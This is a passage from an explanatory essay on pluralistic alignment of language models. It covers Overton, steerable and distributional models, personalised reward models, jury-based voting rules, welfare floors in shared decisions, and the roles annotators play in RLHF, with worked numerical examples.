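People can still disagree under these restrictions. Without a loop of three, the model can freely swap only separate pairs of responses, if any, and Qiu's version of independence applies only to those pairs. A majority vote on a single pair can't produce a cycle, but whoever set the restrictions has already limited how much anyone's vote can change.

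## Pluralistic alignment: several outputs or several models

The rules so far all produce one policy for everybody. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with different values, and much of the work on it gives up the single policy. A model could put several answers into one response, or give different responses to different people. This removes some conflicts, because two people who want different things can both get what they want.

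### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralistic alignment. An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. A steerable model takes on whatever perspective someone chooses, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

The first is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. To find the reasonable answers, developers could survey people, group similar answers together and drop those with too little support. Suppose 60% of people give one answer, 30% a second, 7% a third and 3% a fourth. With a minimum of 5%, the response would include the first three. Developers only need to know how many people give each answer, but whoever sets the minimum decides how small a group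 can be and still have its answer included, regardless of how much the question matters to that group.

To decide whether such a response is better than a single answer, we need to know more than how many people favor each answer. In our first example, the mixed reply to the grieving user was an Overton response, and it was the best reply for the worst-off person but not on average. Listing several views also makes a response longer, which some people dislike. Sorensen and colleagues add that a badly drawn Overton window can create false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. Early systems needed a separate model to merge the views of several other models, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to do the whole task.

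If a steerable model gives Ann her perspective and Ben his, there is no need to compare her gains with his. Someone still has to decide which perspectives the model may adopt. Steering towards a group also brings back disagreement on a smaller scale, because a model asked for a Catholic view has to take a position on questions that Catholics dispute.

A distributional model uses only people's first choices. If 70% of people would answer A and 30% would answer B, it outputs A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A random user then gets the answer they would have given with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Always answering A would raise this to 70%, but the minority would never get B. Steering the model toward each user's own answer could raise it to 100%. Matching the population is therefore a rather poor way to serve individual users, and Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend it for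 other purposes, such as simulating a population or testing a survey.

Their experiments suggest that alignment training makes models worse at this. They measured the distance between models' answers to an international opinion survey and the answers of people in the United States, with 0 meaning a perfect match. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance was 0.37 before alignment training and 0.53 after it. We saw one possible reason earlier, when training on labels split 70–30 produced a policy that gave one answer more than 99.9% of the time.

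Even a model that perfectly matches a population's answers might not be fair. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks which population a model should match, and points out that inequality shapes what people say, so a model that copies their answers may also copy old exclusions.

Sorensen and colleagues also propose testing models against a jury, in which each juror has a utility for every response and a welfare function combines the jurors' utilities. They suggest using power means as the welfare function, and acknowledge that these assume utilities are comparable between jurors. They also suggest counting the jurors whose utility is above a threshold, which needs much less information because only "good enough" has to mean the same for everyone.

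### A personal reward model from shared parts

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalised reward models among the ways to make a model steerable. Training one from scratch for every user would take far more labels than most people would provide. *LoRe* (2025) instead learns a small set of reward functions from everyone's comparisons and gives each person their own mixture of them:

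reward for person n = wₙ₁v₁ + wₙ₂v₂ + … + wₙₖvₖ

The components v₁ to vₖ are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights w. Suppose there are two components, detail and warmth, although real components may not have such clear meanings. Response A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, and response B scores 1 for detail and 2 for warmth. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives A 2.4 and B 1.3, and so picks A 75% of the time. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives A 1.4 and B 1.8, and so picks B 60% of the time.

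With six components, 1,000 people need only 6,000 weights in total. Once the components are fixed, adding a person means estimating six weights, and related work found that ten comparisons can be enough.

LoRe also limits how strongly people can differ, because each person's weights must be non-negative and add up to one. If the second person cared twice as much about everything, their weights could not double to show it. This is like the equal-sum rule for ratings, applied to the components. The limit does no harm when each person's reward model serves only that person, but it affects the result if developers average the rewards.

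### Letting learned preferences vote

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses personal reward models as voters. The pipeline has three stages:

1. Learn the shared components and each annotator's weights, as in LoRe.
2. When a prompt arrives, have the language model write several candidate responses. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
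3. As society's values change, collect a few comparisons from new people, estimate their weights on the old components and add them to the pool of jurors.

The main voting rule is instant runoff, which eliminates the response with the fewest first-choice votes, passes those votes to the jurors' next choices and repeats. Freedman chose it because language models often produce nearly identical responses. Suppose four jurors rank A first, three rank B first, and two rank a rewording of B first and B second. A wins under plurality voting. Under instant runoff, the rewording is eliminated, its two votes pass to B, and B wins five to four.

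But instant runoff can also remove a good compromise. Ann, Ben and Cem all rank y second, so y gets no first-place votes and is eliminated in the first round, although max-min would choose it.

To test the pipeline, Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, using six moral dimensions such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted reward models ordered pairs of responses the same way as the true ones 91% of the time for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. Juries of 30 then used four voting rules to choose among responses to three questions, on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

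When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When juries were drawn evenly from all three centuries, they did on only one of three questions. Chance also mattered more for the mixed juries. On the marriage question, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of 200 randomly drawn juries. The choice of rule and the choice of jurors therefore both matter most when people disagree, which is when developers would most want a jury.

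The numbers come from a small illustration. Freedman set each century's values by hand and supplied the six components instead of learning them, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part of the first stage. Fixed components could also fail in the third stage if people come to care about something that no component captures.

Freedman also proves a bound on how far the jury can lag behind the population. If the jury includes everyone recruited in the last ω periods, and values move by at most δ per period, then using older jurors adds at most

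(ω − 1) × δ / 2

to the distance between the jury's values and the population's. With 11 periods and a δ of 0.02, this is 0.1, on a scale where opposite values are 2 apart. Sampling and estimation errors come on top. A longer window gives a larger jury but an older one. The bound covers values and not decisions, so even a small lag could flip a close vote.

The vote uses only rankings, so multiplying all of a juror's weights by ten doesn't change their ballot. The pipeline therefore doesn't need a common unit for jurors' weights, but like maximal lotteries, it ignores how much each person has at stake.

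### Does a model for each user end the problem?

The case for personal models is strong when a response affects only the person who reads it. In the earlier example, Ann can have x while Ben and Cem have z, and nobody needs to compare their utilities. With the original numbers, their total utility is then 18, compared with 12 for the best single response. Many disagreements are about length, and there is little reason to give everybody responses of the same length.

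Other conflicts remain because a response can affect people other than the user who asked for it. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to handle a toxic chemical, and a detailed answer is worth 1 to each of them. One of them uses it to poison somebody outside the group, who loses 5,000. All 1,000 personal reward models score the detailed answer higher, since the victim is not among the users. To decide whether the model should give it, we have to weigh many small gains against one large loss. Any limit on what the model will say then applies to everyone.

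Developers also need a default for new users. Freedman's method pulls each person's weights towards zero unless their comparisons suggest otherwise, so it would give every response the same score for someone who has made no comparisons. Developers could instead start new users with the average weights, but that average combines other people's preferences and depends on the scale of each person's weights. People who never give feedback would keep the default permanently.

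A reward model with limited capacity can also fail to represent what a minority cares about. Suppose 98 of 100 people care only about length, some preferring long responses and some short, and the other two care only about whether a response respects their religion. Everyone labels the same number of pairs, and the reward model has room for one component. If that component represents length, and each of the 98 picks their preferred length 73% of the time, the average loss on their comparisons falls from 0.69 to 0.58. For one comparison from each person, the total loss falls by about 11. A component for religion would reduce it by at most 0.69 for each of the other two, or 1.4 in total, however strongly they care. The model will therefore learn length, and the two people's personal models will be useless to them. More components would help, but which differences between people the model can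 represent would still depend on the pooled loss.

### Decisions that affect several people

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study models that make decisions affecting more than one person, such as how to allocate kidneys or donated food. They argue that aligning such a model is a social choice problem, even if developers know each person's preferences.

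They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, and that the model repeatedly chooses between two options. A person's welfare is what they gain compared with a model that flips a coin each time:

welfare = average over decisions of [gain from the first option × (chance of choosing it − ½)]

The researchers show that each person's welfare can be worked out from a single list of numbers, one for each feature, which they call the model's impact. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the best model for a given welfare goal is often a standard linear optimisation problem.

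Suppose a model manages food deliveries to a shelter and a pantry. Half of its decisions are between fresh and tinned food, and half are between evening and morning delivery:

| | Shelter's gain | Pantry's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instead of tinned | +6 | −4 |
| Evening instead of morning | −1 | +2 |

The model that maximises the sum always sends fresh food in the evening. The shelter's welfare is then 1.25 and the pantry's is −0.5, so the pantry would be better off with coin flips. If we require that nobody does worse than with coin flips, the best model still delivers in the evening but sends fresh food only 75% of the time. This gives the shelter 0.5 and the pantry 0, so the total falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

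Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor like this always amounts to giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here the pantry's utilities count 1.5 times as much. The overall value of fresh food is then 6 − 6 = 0, so the model can mix the two kinds of food.

We can check this floor without comparing numbers across people, because doubling the pantry's numbers doesn't change whether it does worse than a coin flip. But the sum still needs a common unit. If we double the pantry's numbers, the sum is higher for tinned food, so the floor protects the shelter instead, and the model sends fresh food 58% of the time.

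In the same framework, pooled training gives everyone the same expected welfare as letting a randomly chosen labeller make each decision, provided that developers train and deploy the model on the same mix of decisions and it follows its fitted choice probabilities. Under these conditions, labellers have no reason to lie if they choose without noise, but they gain by exaggerating if their choices are noisy. Ann could gain by lying in our Borda example because the model always gave the response with the highest score.

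A random labeller protects minorities from losing every time, but it ignores how much they have at stake. The researchers fitted preferences to four sets of real choices and calculated how much total welfare this method loses compared with the best model, when everyone counts equally:

| Choices about | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
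| Language model responses | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

In the language model data, which cover 2,387 annotators, the pooled model, the random labeller and even the model with the highest total each left some people worse off than coin flips would have. Floors removed these losses but lowered the average, and a few people accounted for most of that drop. It is hard to be sure who these people are. When the researchers estimated people's effects on one another separately from each half of each person's labels, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39.

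The totals also depend on the assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy, because the utilities come from Bradley-Terry fits. The people who answered the kidney questions were judging who should get a kidney, not waiting for one themselves. Their "welfare" measures how closely the model's choices match their judgments, so it could be high even if those choices were bad for patients.

These data don't prove that a shared decision is always necessary, because developers could give many of the 2,387 annotators different responses. This isn't possible with a kidney, which only one patient can receive. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should choose the weights and floors.

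### Claims and roles instead of utilities

Some philosophers think adding up or balancing preferences is the wrong starting point. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, reject the idea that a model should simply follow human intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both goals give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and neither takes seriously the need to justify the system's actions to those parties. They look instead for principles that come from a process that treats people's claims fairly. A patient's claim to a cautious answer, for example, might rest on a right or an urgent need, and we can recognise either without measuring how pleased the patient would be.

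But claims can conflict, and some are stronger than others. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two people need the same hospital bed and one has a claim three times as strong, a lottery could give that person a 75% chance and the other 25%. Setting those chances requires knowing the three-to-one ratio, which takes as much information as measuring utility on a common ratio scale. If we know only which claim is stronger, we can't tell whether the person with that claim should get a 55% chance or a 95% chance.

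So this approach replaces comparisons of utility with comparisons of claims. That may still be progress, because waiting times and medical urgency are easier to inspect and argue about than private satisfaction. In an earlier essay, Gabriel argued that justice requires particular attention to how AI affects the worst-off, which means comparing people's levels, though not necessarily their levels of utility. The philosopher John Rawls, who also gave priority to the worst-off, compared people's rights, opportunities and income.

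*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even for one person. Preferences change with time and context, and people form them from reasons and values that a single number leaves out. The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate and agree on its standards. A medical assistant and a writing assistant would have different standards, and nobody would try to align one powerful system with the combined preferences of humanity.

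An annotator who marks a response as harmful may be applying a standard, and might personally have enjoyed reading it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current methods for treating such judgments as overall preferences. If most people agree on what a good medical assistant does, developers can train one without weighing one person's loss against another's.

Reaching agreement is difficult when people don't already agree. The result of a negotiation depends on what happens if the talks fail, so people with less to lose can hold out for better terms. We could instead ask which standard nobody could reasonably reject, as many contractualist philosophers do. But to decide whose objection is reasonable, we usually have to compare what each person would lose under the alternatives. Levine, Franklin and colleagues suggest in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems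 could use shortcuts to approximate the agreements people would reach. To predict an agreement, a system still needs some idea of what each side has at stake. Even once a standard is settled, many responses of different lengths and tones could satisfy it.

### What annotators are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three possible reasons for developers to listen to annotators. Suppose an annotator marks a joke as offensive. They might be predicting what the designers would say, which Coyne calls extension. They might be providing evidence about a fact or about the community's standards. Or they might have some authority to decide the matter, as a member of a group that represents the public.

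Each answer implies a different way to handle disagreement:

| Role of annotators | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | What to compare between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | people who judge as the designers do | error | how well they match the designers |
| Evidence about facts | people with relevant knowledge | error | how accurate they are |
| Evidence about community standards | a representative sample, or people who know the community well | part of the answer | nothing, if each counts once |
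| Authority | a random, representative group | a conflict to settle fairly | depends on the rule |

The first three columns follow Coyne. The last column shows that comparing utilities is a problem mainly under authority, where people's own interests or values are at stake. For questions of fact, combining labels cancels out mistakes. If three people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time.

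Coyne recommends different roles for different questions: extension for a model's style, evidence for medication doses and offensiveness, and authority for whether a model should take a stand on a political controversy. A method that suits one role can defeat the purpose of another. OpenAI's InstructGPT project in 2022 openly aimed to match its researchers' preferences, so it made sense to screen out many annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, but the same screening would ruin a panel meant to represent the public.

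All three roles have problems. Extension avoids comparing annotators' interests by leaving them out, and Coyne warns that it can be elitist and paternalistic, though it keeps responsibility clearly with the developer. Evidence requires a fact for the labels to track, and on some moral questions there may be no agreed fact. Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that where people reasonably disagree, human feedback provides neither good enough evidence nor political legitimacy.

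One objection to giving annotators authority is that developers choose, pay and instruct them. Coyne replies that organisations can commit to following the decisions of independent bodies, as governments do with some agencies, but the developer has to agree to this and then not interfere. Otherwise it can use a panel to shift the blame for decisions it still controls.

Separate pipelines also leave developers with several reward models to combine. Coyne accepts that somebody must decide how to weigh offensiveness against accuracy, and suggests asking again whether that decision calls for extension, evidence or authority. If it calls for authority, the panel needs a voting rule. Coyne starts with majority rule, which people can more easily accept when they vote on many issues and win some of them, but a group that is always in the same 30% minority never wins any.
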